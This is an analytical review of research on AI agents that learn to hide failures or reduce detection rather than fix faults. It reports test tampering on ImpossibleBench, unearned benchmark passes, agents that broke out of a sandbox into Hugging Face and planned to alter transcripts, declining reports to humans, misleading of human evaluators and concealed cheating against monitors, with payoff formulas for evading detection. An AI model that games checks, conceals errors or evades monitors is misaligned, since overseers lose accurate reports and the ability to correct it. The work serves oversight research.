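| Policy | True value | Apparent value at h = 50% | Apparent value at h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, training produces a system that hides its errors. At 90%, it produces the best policy, which logs them.

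More suspicion doesn't always help, however. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point. Trying to install CUDA is worth −2.5 points with errors logged and −3.4 with errors hidden. But hiding errors looks better to the evaluator than stopping at every level of suspicion, because stopping always leaves a silent log, while hiding errors leaves one only when the installation fails and otherwise shows a success. When h is 50%, training favors hiding errors. When h is 90%, it favors trying with errors logged, even though the installation will probably fail, because the evaluator treats the silent log from stopping as a likely sign of hidden errors.

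Dye identified this difficulty. Extreme skepticism works when the system should always have something to show, but it also penalizes the system for doing nothing when that is the right decision.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name the ways training can go wrong here. For each history, they calculate how much the person overestimates or underestimates the return. They then average each error over the histories that a policy produces, which gives E⁺ for overestimation and E⁻ for underestimation.

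A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher apparent value. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower true value, meaning that it is underrated less but does worse work. Neither definition requires intent.

Their Theorem 4.5 compares a policy that looks best to the person with one that really is best. It assumes that each history always produces the same log, that the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and that the truly optimal policy does not look best. The policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

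J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

In the installer example with a 50% chance of success and 50% suspicion, hiding errors has a true value of 3 and an apparent value of 4.5. The difference of 1.5 is all overestimation, so this is deceptive inflation. With a 10% chance of success and 90% suspicion, the person would underestimate the policy of stopping by 5.4 points. Trying the installation with normal logging is overjustification, because it removes that underestimate but lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5.

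Overjustification means giving up too much useful work to show the evaluator more. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which leaves the adviser better informed but leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

The other main example shows this more directly. A system has installed the programming language Python and can now install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation adds 5 points and a failure subtracts 1. Normal logging records only failures, so a success leaves the same log as not trying. A more detailed setting also records successes, but each success then produces a long log that the person has to deal with, which subtracts 1 point. If the installation works half the time, the expected score is 2 points with normal logging, 1.5 with detailed logging and 0 for not trying.

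The result depends on the probability the person gives to a silent log meaning a successful installation. Above 30%, training produces a system that doesn't attempt the installation, since it gets credit for a silent log without risking a visible failure. Below 30%, training produces a system that keeps a detailed log. Training never produces the best policy, normal logging, because that policy leaves either a visible failure or the same silent log as not trying.

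Comparing a policy's apparent and true performance doesn't show whether training found the right policy, because the best available policy can look better than it is and a poor one can look worse. The problem also extends beyond the system's own mistakes. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, training favors policies that hide bad luck, or that give up some performance to reveal good luck, even though the system caused neither.

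### An evaluator who knows the policy

These errors disappear on average for an *ideal Bayesian* evaluator, a person who knows exactly what policy the system follows, understands the environment, and updates beliefs by the rules of probability. Lang and colleagues prove that, for such an evaluator, the apparent value of every policy equals its true value.

Suppose the installer that hides its errors has a 50% chance of success. A person who knows its policy knows that a log without CUDA always means a hidden failure, worth −5 points. Half the logs show a success, worth 11 points, and the person rates the other half at −5. The average is 3, which is the policy's true value. The installer that logs its errors still gets 3.5, so training would favor it.

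The person can still be wrong about individual cases. Suppose the system tosses a coin to decide whether to stop after the drivers or to install CUDA with errors hidden. Two-thirds of silent logs then come from stopping, and one-third come from hidden failures. The person rates every silent log at −1, which is 4 points too high for hidden failures and 2 points too low for stopping. These errors cancel out on average because the system stops twice as often as it hides a failure.

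An ideal evaluator who sees no logs could also estimate the average return correctly by working out what the policy will do. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. Anyone who could predict a system's behavior this well would need feedback from observations much less.

### Correcting for what the person can't see

A less demanding approach is to give the training method information about what the person can and can't see. The method then looks for a return function that would explain the person's choices given their beliefs, rather than treating a choice between two logs as a choice between two histories. Lang and colleagues tested this in four settings of the installation examples, with a simulated person whose beliefs they specified exactly. Standard training didn't find the best policy in any of the four, while the corrected method found it in three.

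One of those successes was luck, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge, because the person's choices didn't contain enough information to guarantee the right answer. The same lack of information explains the failure. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the system would have discarded errors. The person's choices therefore reveal only the average of the value of a success when errors would have been logged and its value when they would have been hidden.

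Suppose the person considers a success with errors hidden and a success with errors logged equally likely. Adding 20 points to the value of the first and subtracting 20 from the value of the second wouldn't change any of the person's choices. A training method that settled on the altered values would teach the system to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the person's beliefs and more comparisons to learn from.

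Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It consists of all changes to the returns that could come from assigning different values to individual states and that average to zero under the person's belief for every possible log. The NumPy example has no ambiguity because comparisons between other logs determine the values needed to interpret the silent one. Small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the learned returns. If ambiguity remains, the corrected method can do even worse than standard training.

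The person can't always solve the problem by choosing more cleverly. Suppose a factory agent can do a proper repair, a cosmetic repair or nothing. A successful proper repair looks the same to the owner as a cosmetic one, but proper repairs occasionally fail and leave the machine looking untouched. If the owner favors machines that look repaired, training selects the cosmetic repair, because it always makes the machine look repaired. If the owner favors machines that look untouched, training selects doing nothing. No consistent preference between the two appearances leads to proper repairs. Lang and colleagues prove this with an abstract example of the same form.

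The corrected method is promising, but these experiments were very different from real training. The environments had only a few states, and the method had access to the simulated person's exact beliefs. Real people differ in how they interpret a log, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a large computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling people's expectations about only the features that matter to them.

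### When a helpful assistant hides information

An agent with good goals may still hide information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that wants exactly what its user wants. The assistant and the user may each know things the other doesn't, and the user knows their own preferences better than the assistant does.

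An action is *observation-interfering* if the assistant could have taken another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward that would have given the user strictly more information. One observation is more informative than another if someone who had the first could produce the second from it, by dropping details or adding noise, without knowing the true state. For example, a full log is more informative than a log without its error messages, because someone with the full log could delete the messages, but someone with only the shorter log couldn't restore them.

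An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the user observes. Suppose it installs CUDA with a 50% chance of success on a machine where logging is off. The user then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses half a point on average, so the user doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the user runs the experiment only when the installation worked and gains half a point on average. The assistant shares the user's goal, so it turns logging on. An assistant trained on how its work appears to the user can instead have an incentive to leave logging off.

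When the assistant has private information, however, the best policy can involve interference. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with the user's other software, but can communicate only by removing versions from the list. Suppose five versions are available and two are compatible. The user has a 40% chance of picking a compatible version from the full list, but is certain to pick one if the assistant removes the other three. The best assistant therefore removes them, even though each removal counts as interference because it shortens the list the user sees.

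This seems to contradict a standard result in decision theory, that a person who decides alone and can ignore information never does worse by having more of it. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by considering the assistant's whole policy instead of a single action. If the user knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, the short list shows which versions are compatible, and the full list doesn't. The filtering policy therefore gives the user useful new information, even though each removal on its own takes some away.

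Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best combination of assistant and user policies that avoids interference, if interference is judged over the assistant's whole policy. If the assistant switched to a more informative policy, the user could ignore the extra detail and act as before. The assistant also doesn't need interfering actions if it can send the user unlimited free messages, because it could show the full list and say which versions work. But reading messages takes time, and users may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice.

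Interference doesn't have to give the user false beliefs. A user's beliefs are *calibrated* if, for example, events the user gives a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. Emmons and colleagues show that a user who knows the assistant's policy and how the environment works can form calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes. The interference makes the user less certain, but not systematically wrong. A calibrated belief about which policy the assistant follows is enough. If the assistant keeps learning, the user can also rely on knowing its starting policy and how it updates.

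Human error is another reason to withhold information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual that gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. The user makes more mistakes when the difference looks small, following the formula Lang and colleagues use for comparisons, with β = 1. With the manual, the user sees a difference of 1 or 7 and gets 3.86 points on average. With the summary, the user always expects a difference of 4 and gets 3.93 on average. The gain is small and depends on this model of human error, but it shows that even an honest, well-informed assistant may get better results by leaving something out.

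An assistant may also interfere to learn what the user wants. If the user always picks the better of two options and never explains why, the assistant could misrepresent the options to learn more from the choice. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, it presents two similar computers as if they differed in a way the user cares about, then uses the user's choice to make later decisions. The assistant does this to serve the user, but many users would object. It wouldn't need to do this if the user could state a preference.

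A ban on every action that reduces what people see would therefore rule out some useful filtering. But unless a user knows something about the assistant's policy, they can't tell from a short list whether it removed bad options or inconvenient ones.

### When withholding observations still pays

The simplest case is an evaluator who counts recorded outcomes without asking what is missing, like the regulator who ignores days without readings.

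Withholding observations can also raise an agent's score when the evaluator tries to estimate the state but is wrong about the agent's policy. This is likely during training, because the policy keeps changing. Suppose that an early version of the installer almost never hid its errors, so reviewers learned to assume only a 5% chance of failure when the log is silent. If they keep that belief as training continues, and the installation works half the time, hiding errors looks worth 5.85 points instead of its true value of 3. The reviewers' belief may have been accurate when they formed it, but it becomes less accurate as training rewards the installer for hiding errors.

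Finally, an evaluator may know the agent's policy but not whether there was a report to withhold. The factory owner who allows for breakdowns is right on average, so an agent that always withholds bad reports gains nothing over many months. But it still gains in each bad month, given what the owner believes, so it has no reason to stop. The owner also loses information that would have shown which factories need help most.

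The owner can remove this doubt by keeping a separate record of whether each inspection took place, without counting the faults. If the record shows a completed inspection but the agent presents no report, the owner can again assume the worst.

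## What has been observed in AI training

In theory, an AI system can do better by making its failures harder to find than by avoiding them. Whether real systems do this depends partly on who decides how much gets checked, which may be the AI agent, a human evaluator, or a developer choosing which results to publish. Some well-known cases of cheating don't reduce how much is checked or found. For example, an agent can game the score by copying an answer while every test runs as planned.

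Researchers can also count only the cheating they find. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no model got away with cheating in its published cybersecurity results. That statement could be true even if some cheating went undetected, and AISI acknowledges that the statement has limits.

### Coding agents with access to their own tests

Software projects usually include tests, which run the program and compare its output with the expected result. Coding agents can often edit both the program and the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took problems from existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. An agent that did so would fail the tests,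 so the researchers could identify every pass as a violation without having to observe the violation itself.

GPT-5, the most capable model tested, passed 76% of the tasks based on large software projects when one expected value in the tests was wrong. When two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. These models are more than a year old.

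Claude models mostly passed the tests by changing them. This is the detection channel, because the agent alters what a check will find. OpenAI's models more often left the tests alone and wrote code that passed them but violated the instructions. Much of this is a related failure in which the tests run in full but reward the wrong behavior. The cheating rates are a better measure of disobedience than of intent to hide faults, because an agent that corrects an obviously wrong test also counts as cheating.

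Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the short problems. With loose instructions, GPT-5 cheated on up to 92% of the problems with contradictory tests. When the instructions told it to stop and explain any flawed test, the rate fell to 1%. The same change reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from over 85% to 33%. On the large projects, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

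Limiting access to the tests also helped. Hiding them nearly eliminated successful cheating, but agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored that performance and blocked one form of cheating, but not the others. On the large projects with contradictory tests, letting agents stop and flag a task for a human lowered the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

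Because every pass was a known violation, Zhong and colleagues could also measure how often AI monitors catch cheating, which developers rarely know. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of violations on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the large projects. A developer who moved agents from short problems to large projects could therefore detect about 40% fewer violations even if the agents cheated just as often.

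These experiments tested finished models, so they don't show which part of training produced the behavior.

### Unearned passes on ordinary benchmarks

A pass on an ordinary benchmark may be genuine, so someone has to examine how the agent achieved it. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues audited 3,810 passing attempts by Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if it doesn't reflect a real solution, and a violation if there is also evidence that the agent deliberately used an improper method that mattered for the grade.

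One AI judge assessed each attempt, a second challenged the verdict, and another model settled disagreements. Two of the researchers checked this process by labeling 39 attempts by hand. They agreed on 31, and the AI verdicts matched all 31. This agreement is encouraging, but the sample is small and leaves out the cases people found hardest to judge.

The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks:

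| Model | Tasks attempted | Passed | Violations | Other unearned passes | Remaining passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 22 | 0 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 |

Of the 49 tasks that both Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 passed, Opus 4.7 committed a violation on 24% and Fable 5 on 73%. Fable 5.1 committed a violation on 11% of the tasks it passed. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 2% to 68%, then fell to zero. On the other four benchmarks, no model's rate exceeded 13% in the researchers' comparisons.

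Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5 when passes with violations are counted, but more when they are excluded (32 compared with 13). The count of 13 isn't a fair measure of Fable 5's ability either, because the model might have solved some of the other 39 tasks honestly if it had tried.

Luo and colleagues caution that these rates apply to particular test conditions and are not fixed traits of the models. Most violations involved a reference solution that was accessible in the benchmark. Access to such solutions varied between test runs, which could explain part of the recent fall. The number of attempts also varied. Opus 4.7 had three attempts per task, and a violation in any passing attempt counted, which would inflate its rate and understate the rise to Fable 5.

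A model that stops exploiting a task may fail it, which removes the task from its violation rate. This explains little of the fall in Anthropic's rate, because Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

Most of these violations are a related failure that leaves detection unchanged. The tests ran in full, and copied code may work well, but passing the tests is not evidence that the agent could have written the code itself.

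### Agents that report on their own work

An agent can more directly control whether it is detected when people rely on its own account of what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for solutions. According to the summary of the investigations in *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026), the agents wrongly believed the scorer would audit the transcripts of their work, and discussed ways to alter them. They disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined.

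According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The agents tried to use the detection channel, but there is no evidence that this changed their scores. Hochberg notes that the incident doesn't show that training had favored concealment.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) studied how training affects whether agents alert a human. They trained a model to work in teams of up to nine agents and rewarded each team for the outcome of its task. At ten points between training steps 50 and 200, they put copies of the model into three simulated situations, with 30 runs of each. They report that none of the agents alerted a human.

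In the first, agents could take control away from a human committee or report concerns to an independent inspector. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report, and could inform a regulator. In the third, agents were urged by other agents to join a cyberattack to get credit for a task, and could alert the evaluations team.

| Situation | Reporting at step 50 | Lowest level | Reporting at step 200 | Harmful behavior |
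|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | All runs | At most 7% of runs, from step 100 | At most 7% of runs | No agent took control |
| Doctored safety report | 68% of engineers | 36–38%, at steps 165–170 | 53% of engineers | At least 99% refused to sign |
| Cyberattack | 77% of runs | None, from step 186 | None | No agent joined the attack |

Refusal to do harm stayed almost universal. Reporting declined and stayed low in two of the three situations. In the third, which involved the safety report, it recovered to 68% by step 190 and then slipped. The difference in reporting between steps 50 and 200 in that situation was not statistically significant.

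This is clear evidence of a change in detection, because every run contained the same kind of problem and only the chance that a human heard about it changed. A supervisor who counted reports of planned cyberattacks would have concluded that the problem had disappeared. The agents still noticed it. At least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97% to 100% of runs through step 180, although this fell to 70% at step 200.

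It is weaker evidence of an incentive to stay silent. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. If they are right, the decline is more like the drift in COVID-19 testing when laboratories ran short of supplies than like an agent cutting inspections to improve its score. They also didn't train a comparable single agent, so the decline may not depend on teamwork. In the cyberattack scenario, the agents urging the attack ran on a different version of the model starting at step 186, but reporting had already fallen to between 0% and 3% by step 150.

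### When people do the checking

An agent that can't cancel a human review may still affect how much the reviewer finds. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models that answered questions about long texts or wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program, with bonuses for judging correctly. After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, but the outputs were correct only slightly more often.

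The evaluators had also become worse at finding errors. On programs that were wrong both before and after training, their chance of rejecting the program fell from 70% to 52%. On one version of the question-answering task, it fell from 59% to 35%. They spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so observation intensity had not fallen, but the ascertainment probability had. With the same number of faulty programs, the evaluators would record about 26% fewer faults.

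The programming reward came from only the two simplest tests for each problem, which stood in for a hurried human review. When the researchers instead rewarded models for full correctness, the models' answers improved and their errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the incomplete check caused the problem.

The finding is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of it to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claims, though they acknowledge in a post with the same title that this counter-evidence is "not comprehensive." The original study still shows how people can put the same effort into checking and catch fewer errors, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training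 has this effect.

In an earlier study, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else appropriately. Manipulating someone into giving a good rating is a related failure because it corrupts the rating itself. Targeting also makes the behavior harder to detect. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user, and would need to read about 150 to reduce that chance to 5%.

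In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that training could also lead people to check an agent's work less carefully. Tired users approve an agent's plans quickly, especially if the plans are fluent. If developers count these approvals as successes, training may favor confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. This would happen without anyone intending to weaken oversight.

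Suppose one agent makes errors in 10% of its plans and explains the plans in enough detail for users to catch 80% of the errors. Users reject 8% of its plans. Another agent makes errors in 20% of its plans but writes smooth summaries, and users catch only 30% of the errors. They reject 6% of its plans, so training on approval would favor the worse agent.

Mitchell and colleagues argue their case without measuring the effect. Wen and colleagues' study is a poor test of that argument because its evaluators had a fixed time limit and earned more for correct judgments. Ordinary users can approve a plan after a glance, so the incentive could be stronger for them. A direct test would track how long users review plans as training on their approval continues.

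### When developers choose which result to publish

Developers also optimize scores. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), which Hochberg cites, reported that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on the site before releasing Llama 4.

Testing many variants and publishing the best rating tends to overstate how good the top-rated variant is, because each rating comes from a limited number of votes and so includes some luck. If all 27 variants were equally good and the random error in their ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. On a chess-style rating scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. This is a small advantage, but it could change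 the order of closely matched models.

Developers can partly defend picking the best variant as an ordinary part of product development, because the variants aren't equally good. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top rating will be about 28 points above the average. About half of that gap is real and half is luck, so the chosen model is better than average, but its published rating exaggerates how much better it is.

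People also keep voting after a model's release, and the error disappears if the published rating uses only these new votes. If the rating combines equal numbers of old and new votes, half of the error remains, about 7 points in this example. The number of variants alone is therefore not enough to determine how much Meta's published rating gained from selection.

Here the developer uses a form of the detection channel. Each private test may be accurate, but low ratings are less likely to become public. US pollution data had a similar problem when monitors recorded fewer of the high-pollution days.

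### Penalizing only the cheating that a monitor detects

When developers find that an agent cheats during training, they can have another AI model check for cheating and withhold the reward when it finds any. This detector is called a *training monitor* because its output affects what the agent learns. The agent can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating in ways the monitor tends to miss. Hochberg built a mathematical model of when each option earns the agent more reward.

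An agent in this model faces some tasks that it can solve and some that are impossible. It can work honestly, cheat openly, conceal its cheating, or report that a task is impossible. Completing a task earns a reward of 1. Honest work on a solvable task costs e, while on an impossible task the agent gives up and gets nothing. Cheating costs k, and concealing it costs a further c. The monitor detects open cheating with probability d₁ and concealed cheating with a lower probability, d₂. If every detected cheat loses its reward, the expected payoffs are

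Open cheating: 1 − d₁ − k

Concealed cheating: 1 − d₂ − c − k

Concealed cheating pays more than open cheating if

d₁ − d₂ > c

That is, concealment has to reduce the chance of detection by more than it costs. It also pays more than giving up on an impossible task if

d₂ < 1 − c − k

When concealment and cheating cost little, this holds unless the monitor catches nearly all concealed cheating.

Hochberg illustrates the model with e = 0.05, k = 0.01 and c = 0.02. The monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating. In the last column of the table below, an honest report that a task is impossible earns a reward of 1, and the developer checks 20% of reports and gives no reward for those it finds to be false. None of these numbers are estimates from real training.

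| Action | No penalty | Penalty if detected | No reward for cheating | Penalty and paid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Giving up, impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Reporting a solvable task as impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Reporting an impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

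Without a penalty, open cheating is the best choice on every task. A penalty makes honest work the best choice on solvable tasks, but concealed cheating is best on impossible ones, and the monitor would have to catch more than 97% of it to change that.

In Hochberg's simulation, 30% of tasks are impossible. After the penalty begins, the share of attempts that the monitor flags eventually falls from 29% to 3%, while the actual rate of cheating falls only from about a third of attempts to 30%. A developer who relied on the flags would think cheating had fallen by 90%, when nearly all of the drop in flags came from lower detection.

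Agents often don't know whether they can solve a task. If an agent assigns probability w to a task being impossible, honest work yields an average reward of (1 − w)(1 − e). In the example, concealed cheating yields more once w exceeds 1 − 0.87/0.95, or about 8%. An agent that can't tell which tasks are impossible would put w at 30% for each, so it would eventually cheat and conceal it on every task, including the 70% it could have solved.

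The penalty can appear to work at first, because concealed cheating starts out rare and so takes time to spread. When Hochberg simulated an agent that couldn't tell the tasks apart, the agent became honest on nearly all of them before concealed cheating took over.

A larger penalty may help, but only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest attempts. In the example, an added penalty for detected cheating has to exceed 8.7 times the normal reward to make giving up better than concealed cheating. If the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, the penalty has to exceed 17.4 times the reward.

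### Two alternatives to a penalty

The developer can repair the test so that cheating earns no reward, whether or not it is concealed, instead of penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects. This removes the reason for concealment, but only for flaws the developer has found. Cheating that exploits other flaws may continue, and if a monitor helped find the flaws, those that remain may be the ones it can't detect.

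Developers can also keep the penalty while rewarding agents for honestly reporting impossible tasks. In the example, an honest report earns 1 and concealed cheating earns 0.87, so an agent that knows a task is impossible will report it. Checking reports discourages agents from reporting solvable tasks as impossible.

If the developer checks 20% of reports, concealed cheating is still the agent's best choice when it puts the chance that a task is impossible between about 8% and 35%. The agent avoids reporting because the developer may find that the task was solvable and withhold the reward. Reducing the checks to about 14% removes this range, but the agent then reports every task it thinks has more than an 8% chance of being impossible, including many it could have solved. The right amount of checking also depends on how often the monitor misses concealed cheating, which the developer can't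 learn from the monitor's flags.

The timing of the reward for reports also matters. Hochberg simulated a neural network that used the same internal settings for all tasks. When the reward began at the same time as the penalty, concealed cheating still dominated on impossible tasks in 50 of 100 runs after long training. When the reward was in place before the penalty, the agent ended up reporting impossible tasks in 98 of 100 runs. A likely explanation is that practice on solvable tasks, where reporting earns less than honest work, made the network less inclined to report at all.

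### How well the model fits real training

Several experiments fit the model's general prediction. In one that Hochberg describes, Baker and colleagues penalized a model when a monitor found evidence of cheating in its written reasoning. After prolonged training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. In another, Cundy and Gleave trained models against lie detectors. Models trained against a less accurate detector evaded it and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time, while those trained against a more accurate one gave honest answers. Both experiments are direct examples of training that changes detection. But none of the experiments Hochberg reviews measured the costs and detection probabilities in the formulas, so they don't test the exact conditions.

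Two cases indirectly support the prediction that agents cheat more when they doubt they can solve a task. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) put forbidden shortcuts into puzzle games and automatically recorded when models used them. For most models and games, harder puzzles led to more cheating. The benchmark in the July 2026 incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had previously solved. Tasks from this unsolved group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. But neither case shows that agents were trying to avoid detection, and Roth and colleagues did not penalize detected cheating. Both cases may only show that agents look for shortcuts when honest work fails.

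Hochberg also reanalyzed 266 training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study. In that study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained two small models to write code, rewarding them for passing a visible test and penalizing them when a detector found signs of deception in their internal activity. Hochberg compared how often each model passed the visible test with how often it passed all the tests, including hidden ones. A large gap means many programs passed the visible test but failed others, which can result from ordinary mistakes as well as cheating.

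A low detector score was not a reliable sign of good code. Of the 266 runs, 119 had a score of 0.1 or less, and 75 of these (63%) had a gap of more than 10 percentage points, compared with 56% of all runs. Selecting for low scores therefore did not select better runs, partly because the cutoff was too strict and excluded many runs that had small gaps but whose scores never fell that low. Hochberg then added a second check, which applied the same detector to the original model as it read the trained model's code. Only 67 runs passed both checks, and 33 of them still had gaps above 10 points.

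However, larger penalties went with fewer large gaps:

| Penalty strength | Runs | Runs with a gap above 30 points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 21 | 72% |
| 1 | 86 | 46 | 53% |
| 3 | 90 | 31 | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 13 | 14% |

This counts against a general claim that penalizing detected cheating makes matters worse. It is compatible with Hochberg's model, in which a large enough penalty can stop concealed cheating if the monitor flags it more often than honest work. The runs don't test that explanation, because nobody measured those detection rates. The penalties were also in place throughout training, whereas Hochberg's model concerns a penalty that developers add after they discover cheating.

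The results also depended on how strongly the training discouraged models from moving too far from their original behavior, which Taufeeque and colleagues varied between runs. This restraint was weak in all 33 runs that passed both of Hochberg's checks despite gaps above 10 points. The original study found that models learned to write honest solutions when both the restraint and the penalty were strong.

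## Telling a real improvement from a change in detection

Suppose the number of faults logged at the factory has fallen from 50 a month to 25, and the owner wants to know whether the machines got better or the inspections got worse. Six checks can help, starting with the easiest.

### Count the inspections

The owner can record the number of inspections next to the score, using a count that doesn't come from the agent. If inspections fell from 500 to 250 while logged faults fell from 50 to 25, the drop in inspections is enough to explain the whole improvement. If inspections stayed at 500, the drop in logged faults is consistent with real repairs.

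The comparison is harder when each additional test finds fewer new cases. US hospitals that did 10% more scans recorded about 6% more clots. If that relationship held within one hospital, halving its scans would lower recorded clots by about 34%, because 0.5 to the power 0.6 is 0.66. If recorded clots actually fell by 50%, that would leave a further 24% drop from the lower level to explain. The 34% is probably too high, because the relationship partly reflects sicker patients getting more scans.

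A steady number of inspections doesn't rule out a change in detection, because the agent may have switched to inspecting newer machines or become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, evaluators spent slightly longer on each program than before the training but caught fewer errors.

Some agents can rewrite the software that runs and tests them. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later versions inherit these changes, so the damage can accumulate. If each version's tests catch 5% fewer faults than the last version's, comparing neighboring versions would hardly reveal the decline, but after ten versions the tests catch 40% fewer faults. A developer can guard against this by keeping a copy of the original tests and running them on every version.

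### Compare with outcomes nobody has to look for

Some outcomes get recorded no matter how hard anyone looks for them. In an epidemic, deaths and the number of patients in intensive care come close to this. In the factory, everyone notices when a machine stops the production line.

Suppose a factory has 100 faulty machines, each with a 10% chance of breaking down in a given month, so it has about 10 breakdowns a month. Repairing half of the machines lowers this to about 5, while canceling inspections leaves it at about 10. If the number of logged faults halves but breakdowns don't change, the factory is probably detecting a smaller share of its faults.

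This check is slow because breakdowns are rare. A factory with 100 faulty machines still has a 6% chance of five or fewer breakdowns in a given month. Over six months, the expected totals are 60 and 30 breakdowns, which are much harder to confuse. Deaths from a disease also come weeks after the infections that caused them, and better treatment can reduce deaths even if infections don't fall.

For software, the equivalent test is whether the program fails in use. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a comparison of two ways to check whether an AI agent has installed everything a program needs. 90% of programs passed when a tool only read the code, but 38% passed when the researchers loaded the required packages.

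*AutoTuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that tune the software behind language models, recommends comparing results with numbers the agent cannot influence. Such numbers can be hard to find. The maintenance agent could repair only the faults that stop the production line and neglect those that slowly ruin the product. A coding agent can prevent a crash without fixing its cause. In Matter's experiments, agents had to set up programs that needed a package they had no legitimate way to get. With one system, the agent made the tests pass without the real package, typically by writing a fake replacement, and anyone counting crashes would have recorded this as a success. It did this in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with one.

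### Vary the looking at random

The owner can also vary the number of inspections and compare how many faults are logged. Each month, a coin toss decides whether outside inspectors check 250 or 750 machines, which are chosen at random. Assume for now that the inspectors find every fault in the machines they check and raise no false alarms. With 100 faulty machines, they log about 25 faults in a low month and 75 in a high month. They find 50 more faults in 500 more inspections, so θ, the true share of faulty machines, is 50/500, or 10%. With 50 faulty machines, the counts are about 12.5 and 37.5, so θ is 25/500, or 5%.

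The owner can then return to the 25 faults in the agent's own log and solve M = Nθq for the ascertainment probability:

q = M / (N × θ)
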